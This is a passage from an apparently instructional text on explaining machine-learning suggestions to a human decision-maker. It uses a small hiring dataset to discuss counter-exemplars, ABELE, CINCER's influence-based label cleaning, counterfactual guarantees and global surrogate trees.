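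A high weight on a feature makes cases that differ in it count as more distant, so the nearest counter-exemplar tends to differ in something else. A designer who gives experience a higher weight because they believe it matters most therefore ends up with explanations about the test rather than experience.

The choice of scaling can also change which case is nearest, though it attracts less attention. Experience in the table has a standard deviation of about 3.2 years. If the system divides the gap in years by that figure instead of by the range, and leaves the mismatch at 0 or 1, the distance to 5y rises to 0.63 and 9n becomes the nearest case at 0.50. If it also divides the mismatch by the test's standard deviation, 5y is nearest again. Many programmers would choose a scaling without thinking of it as part of the explanation.

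One solution is to count how many features differ and ignore by how much. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes both methods that count features and methods that measure distance. 5y and 9n tie on a plain count, which would be a reason to show both. A designer who prefers to keep the distance measure can get much the same result by showing the nearest counter-exemplar for each feature that can flip the label on its own.

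Even with a sensible distance measure, exemplars don't reveal which features the model used. Like 9y, exemplars 8y and 10y have a pass and long experience, so they are consistent with a model that uses only experience, one that uses only the test, and the actual tree. Counter-exemplars are more informative when they differ in one feature, as 5y and 9n do. The applicant with seven years' experience who failed the test differs in two, so the recruiter couldn't tell which one led to the Reject. In a hiring file with thirty fields, the nearest past applicant will usually differ in several. Highlighting those fields helps her compare the two people, but some of the differences may not affect the label. Changing one value at a time, as when checking a rule, shows which ones do.

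Similarity to 9y also doesn't show that 8y or 10y contributed to the suggestion. Tracing a suggestion to particular training records requires other methods.

### How many cases to show

The recruiter can tell from exemplars 8y and 10y and counter-exemplar 5y that the boundary for applicants who passed lies somewhere between five and eight years, but not how the model treats someone with six or seven. Adding 6y as an exemplar would narrow the gap to a single year, but 6y is only joint fourth nearest to 9y, so a system that shows the two or three nearest exemplars will leave it out. An exemplar close to the counter-exemplar is more useful for locating the boundary than another one close to the case. Such an exemplar is easy to choose with two features, but with twenty the boundary can bend in many directions, and a handful of cases can't show its shape however well the system chooses them.

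Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, indirectly tested how many examples to show. They gave a nearest-neighbour classifier a small set of exemplar and counter-exemplar images, and it gave each new image the label of the closest one in the set. With one to four images, their generated exemplars led to better accuracy than real images picked by two standard selection methods. As the number grew, the generated images began to interfere with classification, and one of the selection methods gave better accuracy. This is evidence about how much information the images carry for a program that compares each new image with the whole set, whereas a person may tire well before four images or may benefit from ten.

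### The model's label or the recorded decision

Exemplars and counter-exemplars are defined by the model's label, because their purpose is to explain the model. In the hiring table, defining them by the recruiter's final decision would give the same result, because the tree's label matches her decision for all twelve applicants. Once she starts refusing suggestions, some of her decisions will differ from the tree's labels.

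Suppose that last week the recruiter turned down a suggestion and stored Reject for an applicant with eleven years who passed. If the tree keeps its shape, it still labels that applicant Hire, so 11y qualifies as an exemplar for 9y, at a distance of 0.09. If the screen shows only the model's label, the recruiter sees someone she rejected presented as a Hire. If it shows only her decision, an unexplained Reject appears among the cases meant to support Hire. Printing both ("model: Hire, your decision: Reject") avoids the confusion and gives her a recent precedent for keeping her Reject. Leaving out every record on which she and the model disagree would remove the best evidence against the suggestion, though it would make the display tidier.

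In Frank, counter-exemplars are records to which the model gives the user's label, u. When there are more than two labels, this narrower definition excludes cases with a label that neither the user nor the model proposed. For the same reason, it makes sense to show only the counterfactual rules that lead to u.

### Generating similar images with ABELE

Comparing attribute values one by one doesn't work for images, because two photographs of the same mole, taken a few millimetres apart, can differ in nearly every pixel. ABELE, which Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues introduced in 2020, adapts LORE's neighbour search to images by working in a latent space, where a short list of numbers represents each picture.

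An adversarial autoencoder, a set of three neural networks, learns this space from a collection of images. The encoder compresses an image into a list of latent numbers, and the decoder turns a list back into an image. The discriminator gives each list a score from 0 to 1 for how plausibly it could represent a real image. ABELE then explains a label as follows.

1. The encoder turns the image into its latent numbers. The original experiments used 4 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs.
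2. A genetic algorithm generates neighbours of that list, as in LORE. The discriminator checks each neighbour, the decoder turns it into an image, and the classifier labels the image.
3. ABELE fits a decision tree to the latent neighbours and their labels, and reads off a local decision rule and counterfactual rules as LORE does.
4. It generates new latent lists at random and keeps those that satisfy the rule, for exemplars, or a counterfactual rule, for counter-exemplars.
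5. The discriminator filters out the implausible ones, by default those that score below 0.5. A higher threshold gives more reliable images and a lower one saves time.
6. The decoder turns the remaining lists into the images that the user sees.

The tree in the third step is a surrogate, so the labels of the finished images are predictions of the classifier's output. The published procedure doesn't include running the classifier on those images to check. This could matter because when the first version of LORE built new cases from counterfactual rules, the model's output differed from the rule's prediction in about four cases out of ten. A builder can run the classifier once on each finished image and discard any whose label is wrong.

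The results for handwritten digits are easy to interpret. The exemplars for a nine include shapes that look much like a four but have a closed loop at the top. In the counter-exemplars, a gap in the loop changes the label to four. ABELE can also move in small steps from the latent numbers of the original to those of a counter-exemplar and decode each step, so the user sees the nine turn into a four. This shows where the boundary lies along one path. For 9y, the equivalent would be to lower the experience one year at a time and see the label change between six and five years.

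To indicate which parts of an image matter, ABELE takes the difference between the original and each exemplar at every pixel and maps the median. Guidotti and colleagues interpret the areas that barely differ as ones that must stay the same for the image to keep its label. That goes a little too far, since an area may look constant only because none of the exemplars varied it. The areas that do differ are safer to interpret, provided the classifier actually gives the exemplars the same label.

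Medical images are much harder to generate. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) adapted ABELE to a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight types. The first autoencoders suffered from mode collapse, in which the generator produces the same few images over and over. The researchers overcame this by training in stages, from images of 7 × 7 pixels up to 224 × 224, by adding noise, and by having the discriminator reject whole batches of images that looked too similar. The final version used 256 latent numbers and had a reconstruction error of 0.08 for the most common type of lesion and 0.24 for the rarest, so the exemplars are probably least accurate for the conditions doctors see least often.

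The latent rules don't help a doctor. For one mole, the rule began with "feature 7 is greater than −1.01", and nobody can say what feature 7 stands for. The doctor therefore has to rely on the images, and the interface showed four exemplars and one counter-exemplar. The classifier labelled 41 of the 100 neighbours generated around that mole as ordinary moles, 26 as benign keratosis, 18 as basal cell carcinoma (a skin cancer), and the rest as two other types. A single counter-exemplar can show only one of those four alternatives. The counterfactual rule led to basal cell carcinoma, although benign keratosis was more common among the neighbours.

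The plausibility filter tests only whether an image resembles the training data, so exemplars for a wrong diagnosis can look as convincing as exemplars for a right one. This classifier's balanced accuracy (the share of each lesion type that it recognised, averaged across types) was 0.838 on held-out images from the same collection but 0.488 on the official test set. Metta and colleagues suspect that the official set contained kinds of lesion that the classifier had never learned.

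### A survey with skin-lesion images

*Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same group, reports an online survey that showed these explanations to 156 participants, about 40 of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. The survey used an earlier generation of image classifiers, but its main finding may well still hold because it concerns how people react to similar cases.

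Each of the ten questions had four tasks. The participants first saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two possible diagnoses. Then they saw an image with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in the label from 0 to 100. They rated their confidence again after seeing the explanation, then rated how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars had helped. The participants did not learn whether their answers were right. In the sixth question, the researchers deliberately used a wrong label, with exemplars and counter-exemplars that matched it.

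| Result | Medical or dermatology training | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with the explanation | 91.3% | 78.7% |
| Confidence in the wrong label, before the explanation | 39.2 | 54.4 |
| Confidence in the wrong label, after the explanation | 61.8 | 76.3 |

The scores in the first row don't show how much the exemplars helped, although they seem high for a difficult visual task, especially among people without medical training. Participants chose between only two diagnoses, so guessing would have given 50%, and the paper describes no comparison with people who diagnosed the same images unaided. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 91% came from the exemplars and how much from medical training.

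The lower rows are more troubling. Confidence rose on most questions after people saw the explanation, and it rose most on the one label that was wrong. People with medical training had rightly given that label the lowest confidence of the ten, but the exemplars removed much of their suspicion. Seeing several similar pictures with the same label seems to make the label more believable, whether or not it is correct. This isn't yet over-reliance in the strict sense, because the survey measured confidence and not whether people would accept the diagnosis, but one would expect to see such a rise shortly before they accepted it.

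Metta and colleagues also report that the medically trained participants trusted the classifier less after the wrong label. Their average confidence fell from 78 over the first five questions to 64 over the last four, while the participants as a whole showed no significant drop. Some of the experts' drop may come from harder images, since the later questions used different ones and the experts' confidence varied by far more than 14 points between correctly labelled images. Participants over 55 started with low confidence, and the explanations lowered it further.

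Both groups rated exemplars as more helpful than counter-exemplars. The researchers suggest this is because there were eight types of lesion, so a counter-exemplar illustrates just one of seven alternatives. If they are right, the result shouldn't apply to a choice between Hire and Reject, where there is only one alternative.

### What a counter-exemplar guarantees

Seeing 9n beside 9y doesn't prove that the model rejects anyone who fails the test, though a recruiter may well conclude this, and it is true of the hiring tree. The same reasoning leads to a false conclusion when the case is 9n, the model suggests Reject, and the system shows 9y as the counter-exemplar. The recruiter could then conclude that passing the test leads to Hire, but the tree rejects 5y, who also passed.

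Amgoud and Cooper's paper sorts counterfactual explanations by what they guarantee. Necessary reasons are values whose absence would change the label, and sufficient reasons are values whose presence would change it. Each comes in a global form, about a label in general, and a local form, about one case. Among the local sufficient reasons, Amgoud and Cooper separate sceptical ones, which always work, from credulous ones, which work at least once. (Sceptical here has nothing to do with skeptical learning.)

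| Kind | What it guarantees | Example from the hiring tree | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No case without these values gets the label | For Hire: passed the test | No |
| Local necessary | Changing exactly these values of the case, to anything else, changes its label | For 9y: passed the test | No |
| Global sufficient | Every case with these values gets a different label | Against Hire: failed the test | Yes |
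| Local sufficient, sceptical | The same, using only values that the current case lacks | Against Hire for 9y: failed the test | No |
| Local sufficient, credulous | One altered version of the current case gets a different label | Against Reject for 9n: passed the test | Yes |

Nine years of experience is missing from the second row because it isn't a necessary reason for 9y. Changing it to four would flip the label, but changing it to ten would not. The applicant with four years who failed has no necessary reason. The tree might still output Reject after a change to the experience, the test result or both, since two years and a pass also leads to Reject.

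Amgoud and Cooper prove that every explainer that picks the nearest case with a different label produces credulous reasons, whatever distance it uses. Tuning the weights or the scaling therefore changes which counter-exemplar the recruiter sees, but doesn't make it a guarantee about other applicants. The guarantee covers only the one altered case, and only if the model has labelled that case, which is another reason to run the classifier on ABELE's finished images.

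One of the paper's impossibility results is that no explainer can always return an answer, use only values that the case lacks, and guarantee a different label wherever those values occur. For example, the tree rejects 5y for having too little experience, so the natural answer is "eight years". But an applicant with eight years who failed the test would still be rejected. Adding "and passed the test" would guarantee a different label, but 5y has already passed, so the answer would include a value that the case already has. A designer therefore has to give up one of the three properties, and nearest-case methods give up the guarantee.

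Amgoud and Cooper favour necessary reasons where they exist, because they are short and research in cognitive science suggests that people like short explanations. Their paper doesn't test this on users. Finding most of these reasons is also NP-hard for classifiers in general, so no known method is fast in every case, though some of these problems are tractable for decision trees.

A program can instantly check every branch of a tree the size of the hiring one, so the system can attach a guarantee to a counter-exemplar whenever the guarantee holds. Beside 9n it can print "the model rejects everyone who failed the test", and beside 5y "the model rejects everyone with 5 years or less". If 9y is the counter-exemplar for 9n, it should also print the limit, "a pass changes the label only for applicants with more than 5 years". If the model is opaque and the system can only query it, the system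 can usually report only that the model gave this one case a different label.

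## Finding the past decisions behind a suggestion

A past record can resemble the current case without having affected the model's suggestion. Suppose a new applicant, 11y, has eleven years of experience and passed the test. The recruiter enters Reject, but the tree suggests Hire and gives the recruiter's label a probability, P(u), of only 0.14. The most direct way to find the past decisions behind the suggestion is to delete one past record, refit the tree, and see how much P(u) rises.

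| Deleted record | Final label | Distance from 11y | P(Reject) for 11y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12y | Hire | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 10y | Hire | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 6y | Hire | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 5y | Reject | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 9n | Reject | 0.59 | 0.14 |

Deleting 6y raises the probability of Reject, while deleting 5y has no effect, even though the two are almost equally far from 11y. 6y also has exactly as much influence as 12y, which is far more similar to 11y, because all five Hires on the tree's Hire branch carry the same weight. Influence is less tidy in neural networks, because all the records share one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An unusual record that barely resembles the current case can shift the suggestion towards its own outcome, while a nearly identical record that the model already predicts well may have almost no effect.

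The table also shows that a single record can have little effect. Without 12y the tree still suggests Hire, at 0.83, and if its structure stays the same it will keep suggesting Hire until all five Hires are removed. A system that presents 12y as "the reason" for the objection should therefore also show the size of the effect.

### How CINCER picks a record to question

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* introduced CINCER in 2021. When the model disagrees with a user's label, CINCER looks for the past decision that most supports the model's suggestion. Ordinary skeptical learning checks only incoming labels, so early mistakes stay in the training data. CINCER gives the user another chance to catch them.

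1. The system computes the margin, P(m) − P(u), which CINCER uses in place of Frank's skepticism score. If the margin is below a threshold, the system stores u without a question.
2. If the margin reaches the threshold, the system looks for the training record whose removal would raise P(u) the most.
3. It considers only records whose stored label is m.
4. The user sees the current case and the chosen record together, and can change either label, both or neither.
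5. The system stores the answers and retrains the model.

The margin for 11y is about 0.71, well above the 0.2 that CINCER's designers used. The search leaves the five Hires tied. If the system breaks the tie by similarity, 10y and 12y remain, and we can suppose it shows 12y, whom the recruiter hired three years ago.

The restriction in step 3 makes the pair easier to interpret, because the old decision to hire 12y and the decision to reject 11y are probably not both right. Without it, the top record might be a Reject that affects the network indirectly, and the recruiter couldn't see why it counted against her. The chosen record can still look nothing like the current case, because outliers often have a large influence. The CINCER paper suggests searching only among similar records when this is a problem. That makes the pair clearer, but the record shown may no longer be the one with the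 largest effect.

CINCER calls the record it chooses a "counter-example", which is easy to confuse with a counter-exemplar. The chosen record, 12y, is a conflicting past decision whose stored label, Hire, supports the model's suggestion over the recruiter's decision. A counter-exemplar for 11y would be 5y, which the model labels Reject. A developer who took a list from each kind of software and put both under the heading "counter-examples" would be mixing evidence for the suggestion with cases where the model decides otherwise.

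Showing the record lets the user check whether the model objects for a good reason. Highlighting the important attributes of a case may not allow this check. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations (2020)*, researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog pictures. The highlighted regions for a mislabelled picture looked much the same whether the model had trained on the right label or the wrong one. People did spot the errors, but mostly by looking at the predicted label.

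### Estimating what a deletion would do

Refitting after each deletion is easy with a tree and twelve records, but with a neural network and 50,000 records, choosing a single record to show could take 50,000 training runs. CINCER instead uses influence functions, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces to robust statistics.

Training looks for parameters that make the model's average loss, its penalty for poor predictions, as small as possible. Each record pulls the parameters towards values that suit it, and at the minimum the pulls balance. An influence function estimates how far the parameters would drift if one record stopped pulling, and what that would do to P(u):

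change in P(u) ≈ ∇P(u) · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(k) ÷ n

Here ∇loss(k) is the gradient of the loss on record k, which measures the direction and strength of that record's pull on the parameters. H is the Hessian, or curvature, of the average loss over all n records, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. ∇P(u) measures how P(u) changes as the parameters change.

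A very crude model shows the formula at work. Of the seven applicants with more than 5 years of experience, the recruiter rejected two. Imagine a model that ignores the test and gives all seven the same probability of Reject, 2/7 or 0.29. That probability is its only parameter, so ∇P(u) is 1. With the usual log loss, each Hire has a gradient of 1 ÷ (1 − 2/7) = 1.4, and the Hessian is 4.9. The estimated effect of deleting one Hire is:

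1.4 ÷ 4.9 ÷ 7 = 0.041

Actually deleting the record and refitting gives 2/6 − 2/7 = 0.048. The estimate is a little low because the formula treats a deletion as a tiny change, but here it removes one of only seven records. The error shrinks as the number of records grows.

With log loss, which CINCER assumes, this formula ranks records in the same order as how much they add to the loss on the current case with label u. The CINCER paper concludes that the record that best explains an objection is also the most informative one to correct. The derivation supports this only for the current case, so correcting 12y might matter a lot for 11y but hardly at all for the next fifty applicants.

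### Why CINCER replaces the Hessian

The formula divides by curvature, so it works only if the curvature is positive. This is true at the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, but developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum, and wrong labels distort the curvature further. If H in the crude model were −4.9, the estimate would change sign, and the past decision that most supports the suggestion would appear to count against it. If H were 0.01, the estimated change in probability would be 20, which is impossible.

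CINCER's rankings stayed unreliable after extra fine-tuning, damping and a slower, more thorough version of the standard estimator. CINCER then replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. To compute this matrix, the system finds the gradient of the log-probability of every possible label for each training record, multiplies each gradient by itself, and averages the results, weighted by the model's probabilities. Because the matrix consists of squares, it can't have negative curvature. It can still be flat in some directions, so an implementation may need to add a small constant before inverting it. When the model's probabilities match the data, the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian. In the crude model, the match is exact and both equal 4.9.

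The Fisher matrix for a network with a million parameters would have a trillion entries, so CINCER computes it only for the top layer, which turns the network's internal features into label probabilities. It combines the inverted matrix with the gradient for the current case once, then scores each past record with a single multiplication of two lists of numbers. In tests that counted the mislabelled records among each method's top five or ten candidates, the full Fisher matrix generally did best, with the top-layer version a close second and the standard Hessian-based estimator behind both.

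### What the experiments found

The tests used five public datasets on incomes, breast tumours, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The researchers corrupted 20% of the training labels at random. They started each model on 100 records, or 500 for the newsgroup posts, with the same error rate. New records then arrived one at a time. The researchers simulated the annotators by using the original labels as their answers.

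CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more labels than two alternatives: ordinary skeptical learning, and a method that found the same past record but deleted it, instead of correcting it, when the annotator stood by the new label. CINCER also produced more accurate models. It detected about 75% of the mislabelled records, against about 50% for other methods, and only about 5% of its queries involved no corrupted record. In some of the other 95%, the new label was right and the old one was wrong, so CINCER's objection to the new label wasn't justified. About a third of the corrections were to past decisions.

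The methods used similar numbers of questions, between about 20 and 60 per dataset, but each CINCER question requires the user to check two records, so some of its advantage over ordinary skeptical learning comes from the user's extra work. A fairer comparison is with a version that also has the user check two records but shows the nearest record instead of the most influential one. That version always gave a less accurate model, even on the income data, where it cleaned just as many labels. This is the paper's best evidence that influence provides a benefit beyond similarity.

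A 20% error rate is plausible. According to a talk on *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, about half the users of the earlier phone system got between 10% and 25% of their labels wrong, and another 27% did worse. It is less realistic to assume that errors are random. If a recruiter is consistently biased against people who changed careers, each old decision CINCER shows her will look right to her. CINCER's designers acknowledge that systematic errors affect whole groups of records and suggest that later work could correct several records at once.

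A simulated annotator never gets tired or defends a decision out of pride. Bontempelli and colleagues note that showing past examples could help with errors from the opening phase, but their Trento trial didn't test this.

### An old mistake or a changed policy

When the recruiter sees 11y beside 12y, she has four possible answers. If the tree keeps its shape, they have these effects on the next applicant with eleven years and a pass:

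| New label for 11y | New label for 12y | A likely reason | P(Reject) next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | Hire | She made a slip today | 0.13 |
| Reject | Reject | She made a mistake three years ago | 0.38 |
| Reject | Hire | She knows something that the two attributes leave out | 0.25 |
| Hire | Reject | She misjudged both | 0.25 |

The second answer might also change the tree's shape. A tree that splits off applicants with more than ten years of experience would assign 0.75 to Reject for them, so two labels could be enough to create a new rule against them.

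None of the four answers quite fits a change of policy. Suppose the company decided last month to stop hiring people with more than ten years of experience for a junior post. Hiring the candidate with 12 years was correct under the old policy, and rejecting the one with 11 years is correct under the new one. But the two records would look the same if the old Hire had been a mistake, with similar experience, the same test result and opposite labels. Dates would help, but an old decision may also have been wrong when it was made, so the recruiter has to say whether it was a mistake or the policy changed.

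CINCER has no way to record her answer because it assumes each case has one correct label. The simplest addition is to ask whether the old decision was wrong when she made it. *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea for systems whose categories change over time. Its method detects a change and asks the user what kind it was. In simulations, a few such questions often improved predictions substantially.

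If the policy has changed, the system should keep the original final label and add a separate training label under the new policy. Overwriting the original Hire label would falsify the record of who was hired, while continuing to train on it would teach the model the old policy. Keeping separate labels and an edit log also limits the risk that a user will rewrite past decisions to hide bad ones or, as the CINCER paper warns, to deliberately corrupt the model.

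### How far to trust an influence estimate

The Fisher matrix makes the calculation more stable, but a single stable answer may not exist. Training a network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the records are random. Deleting 12y might therefore raise P(u) in one run and lower it in another. To account for this, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as a change in the whole distribution of outcomes. In one small example, deleting one record shifted the average prediction the most, while deleting another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain, an effect that an ordinary influence score would miss.

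Their paper also gives some support to influence functions by showing that they approximate the effect of downweighting a record throughout a long training run, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. This helps explain why the method often works on networks that violate its original assumptions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian and matches the best classical estimates.

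Adding noise to the data or removing a few examples can also significantly reorder the rankings, according to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025). This is a problem for skeptical learning, where the training data grows with every decision. The recruiter could ask about 11y on Monday and again on Tuesday and see a different past decision each time, although nothing about 11y had changed.

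Even a stable ranking may not put the kind of record the user expects at the top. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every training sentence with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained a second language model without them. Comparing the two models identified queries that the full model got right only because of those sentences. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each query had the property. The best method reached 86% for one construction, as in "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts it reached at most 35%, and many of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. In the grammar tests, most of the top sentences without the property were still indirectly relevant. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, so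 it can be a better choice when the relevant property is visible in the text. The study used small language models, which are very different from a model trained on a hiring table, but its results are a reason not to assume that the top-ranked record shares the feature that matters.

A high influence score also doesn't mean a label is wrong. *TAKE* (2026) explains that once a model has finished training, clean and easy records have almost no gradient left, so noisy and difficult records dominate the scores. A correct decision about an unusual applicant could therefore come up repeatedly. Wording the interface's question as "Was this a mistake?" may push the recruiter into "correcting" her most careful decisions.

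The benefit of cleaning depends on how many labels are wrong. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), three detectors all flagged the same 7,598 apps out of 870,514, and neither removing suspected errors nor flipping those labels improved the model. The apps flagged by all three were less than 1% of the data, whereas 20% of the labels were wrong in CINCER's experiments. The test labels also probably contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Hiring data has this problem too if the only measure of accuracy is agreement with the recruiter's own final labels.

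Sometimes a bad suggestion comes from missing records rather than a wrong one. The tree may suggest Hire for 11y because the recruiter has never recorded a rejection of a very experienced applicant, and deleting records one at a time won't reveal that gap. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) found that AI practitioners had varied ideas about what causes a model's errors, and the usual deletion methods address only one of them.

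For a small tree, a builder can skip the approximation and refit after each deletion. For a network, the system can use influence functions to choose a candidate, then retrain without it to check that P(u) rises. CINCER already retrains from scratch after each new record, so one more run is feasible, though a few runs with different random seeds would be better. Checking the whole ranking this way takes far more computation. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 records, averaged over 50 seeds.

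Another option is a model that explicitly links its predictions to past records. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) passes a neural network's internal features to a simpler classifier, such as one that labels a case by its nearest neighbours, which then makes the final prediction. The system can identify the training records that produced a decision and those it would have to remove to change the decision. The paper does not establish whether this helps real users.

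### Excluding a source and running the system again

*Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype from October 2026 for AI assistants that gather information from several tools before they answer. The prototype ranks the sources behind an answer, and the user can exclude one and run the assistant again. In a career-advice example, the student's social media profile ranked first with a score of 0.74. Without it, the recommendation changed from policy analyst to data scientist.

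The ranking measures similarity. Its largest component, with a weight of 0.4, compares the text of a source with the final answer, and most of the rest compares the source with the assistant's intermediate steps. Anbalagan and colleagues say the scores aren't causal. The second run is better evidence because it removes the source. They also tested three scenarios with invented data, and each time the answer changed more without the top source than without the bottom one. They don't report how much the answer varies when the assistant runs again with nothing removed, so some of the change could be ordinary variation.

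Fifty people tried the prototype in guided sessions, and 46 gave it a thumbs-up for helping them understand and trust the recommendation. The researchers call the evaluation formative, meaning it was meant to guide the design. It had no comparison group and didn't test whether participants became better at rejecting bad recommendations. Because a single rating covered both understanding and trust, it also doesn't show whether participants understood the recommendation or the display merely reassured them.

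These assistants can easily exclude a source because doing so changes only the model's input. The same would be true of a language model given retrieved precedents. Excluding a past decision from a trained model, however, requires refitting the model. Refitting the hiring tree takes a moment, so the recruiter could remove 12y, see that the suggestion is still Hire, and learn that changing that one old decision wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

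## Summarising the whole model for the user

The rule for 9y covers only experienced applicants who passed the test. Without a global overview, the recruiter would discover how the model treats other applicants one disagreement at a time. The overview covers every kind of applicant. Like a local rule, it is exact if it comes from the model's own tree, but only an estimate if the system fits a surrogate tree or rule list to an opaque model.

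### Showing the model's own tree

The whole hiring tree fits in a few lines:

```
More than 5 years of experience?
├── no:  Reject  (5 records)
└── yes: Passed the test?
         ├── no:  Reject  (2 records)
         └── yes: Hire    (5 records)
```

The recruiter can now see the policy for everyone the Hire rule leaves out. The record counts show that some parts of this policy are based on fewer of her past decisions than others. The middle leaf (end point) of the tree is based on two rejections, of applicants with seven and nine years of experience. Even if she normally hired half of such applicants, she would reject two in a row a quarter of the time. If she had hired the one with nine years, a tree grown on the same twelve records would suggest Hire for anyone who failed the test but had more than about eight years of experience.

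This tree has only three leaves, and a local explanation that includes the Hire rule and its two counterfactual rules already covers all of them, so the overview adds only the counts. The overview adds more in a larger tree. With 30 leaves, a local rule and two counterfactual rules would omit 27 of them.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) lists the usual measures of a tree's complexity as its depth, total number of nodes and number of leaves. The hiring tree has a depth of two, with five nodes and three leaves. The number of leaves is the most useful measure for a designer, since each leaf is one rule to read.

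Frank can display its incremental tree next to the local rule, but its simulated users saw only exemplars and counter-exemplars, so the experiments don't show whether displaying the tree helps users.

### Fitting a surrogate to the whole model

In a few lines of code, State and colleagues build a global surrogate. They train a neural network, use it to label the records it was trained on, and fit a tree to those labels, with a depth of at most three and at most eight leaves. The procedure resembles the one for a local surrogate, except that the cases come from the whole range of the data.

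The surrogate must learn from the model's labels, m, not from the recruiter's final decisions, y. A tree fitted to y would be a second model of the recruiter. It might look sensible and predict her decisions well, but it wouldn't describe the model making the suggestions. Since the surrogate doesn't need final decisions, the system can also train it on applicants nobody has decided on yet.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, define the best surrogate as the one that minimises:

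disagreement with the model + λ × complexity of the surrogate

Disagreement is the average penalty for differing from the model, and λ sets the price of complexity. Suppose an opaque model gives the same labels as the hiring tree, disagreement is the share of the twelve records on which the labels differ, and complexity is the number of leaves. The best surrogate then depends on λ:

| Surrogate | Leaves | Disagreement | Total, λ = 0.05 | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.3 |
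|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Reject | 1 | 5/12 | 0.47 | 0.62 | **0.72** |
| Hire if more than 5 years | 2 | 2/12 | 0.27 | **0.57** | 0.77 |
| The full hiring tree | 3 | 0 | **0.15** | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Pruning a tree, which means cutting off branches that contribute little, involves the same trade-off. Going from three leaves to two gives the recruiter one less rule to read but lowers fidelity by 17 percentage points, to 83%. The shorter tree leaves out the attitude test and is wrong about every experienced applicant who failed it, even though 83% sounds respectable.

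An average hides this because all the errors are in one leaf. The Reject leaf agrees with the model on all five of its records, but the Hire leaf agrees on only five of seven. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away patterns that differ across parts of the data, and recommends flagging regions where the surrogate is unreliable. Printing the fidelity beside each leaf is an easy way to do that.

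A limit on depth needs the same caution, because Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) prove in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* that it can remove a condition that decides the outcome for a whole group. Perfect fidelity isn't enough by itself either, since a summary can match every label while naming attributes the model doesn't use. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found in *How do I fool you?* that a misleading summary made domain experts 9.8 times more likely to trust a model.

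Some surrogates match the model exactly. For a random forest or a boosted ensemble of trees, one can build a single decision tree that gives the same label in every case, a result that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits to Vidal and Schiffer. The method finds the smallest such tree, but even that may be far too large to read, and just checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard. For a surrogate that only needs to be close, the survey suggests reusing solvers that search for an optimal tree, with the model's outputs in place of the true labels. The designer can then set a maximum depth, or require that more experience never counts against an applicant, and get the most faithful tree that meets the requirement. But if the model does count experience against some applicants, a tree built under that second requirement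 will not show it.

Different trees can fit the same labels equally well. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) therefore advises pruning surrogate trees and fitting them deterministically, so that the same data always gives the same tree. This is sensible for an overview because a recruiter who sees a new layout will assume the model has changed. As with a single rule, the builder should still compare a few alternative trees during testing.

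### Summaries built from local explanations

A surrogate tree divides the whole range of possible cases, including parts with no data. *CFIRE* instead builds a list of rules from the bottom up. It runs a local explainer on many cases and finds sets of attributes that the explainer often marks as important together. For each set, it draws boxes around cases to which the model gives the same label. It then picks a small number of boxes that together cover the cases, and each box becomes a rule.

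Each box is the smallest one that contains its cases, so CFIRE never produces an open-ended condition. For the hiring data, a Hire box could be "6 to 12 years and passed the test". The open-ended Hire rule covers the applicant with 30 years of experience, but this applicant would fall outside every box, and the recruiter would learn that the summary doesn't cover them.

Müller and colleagues, who developed CFIRE, tested it on 14 datasets, with 50 well-performing models for each. Testing many models per dataset matters because equally accurate models can differ in how easy they are to summarise, so a good result on one model may be luck. CFIRE found suitable rules for nearly all 700 models.

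*ExplainReduce* (2025) also starts from local explanations. It keeps a small set of the simple models that explainers fit around single cases as the summary. Its fidelity score is an average error, so lower is better, but the direction of the scale can differ between papers.

A much shorter kind of summary only names the attributes that matter. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) judges a set of attributes by how consistently the model labels cases that share the same values for them. To score experience on the hiring data, take a random record, draw a record with the same number of years (possibly the same one), and find the chance that the model gives both the same label. The result depends heavily on which cases are available:

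| Attribute | Twelve past records | Every combination of 1 to 12 years with a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Test result | 0.69 | 0.76 |

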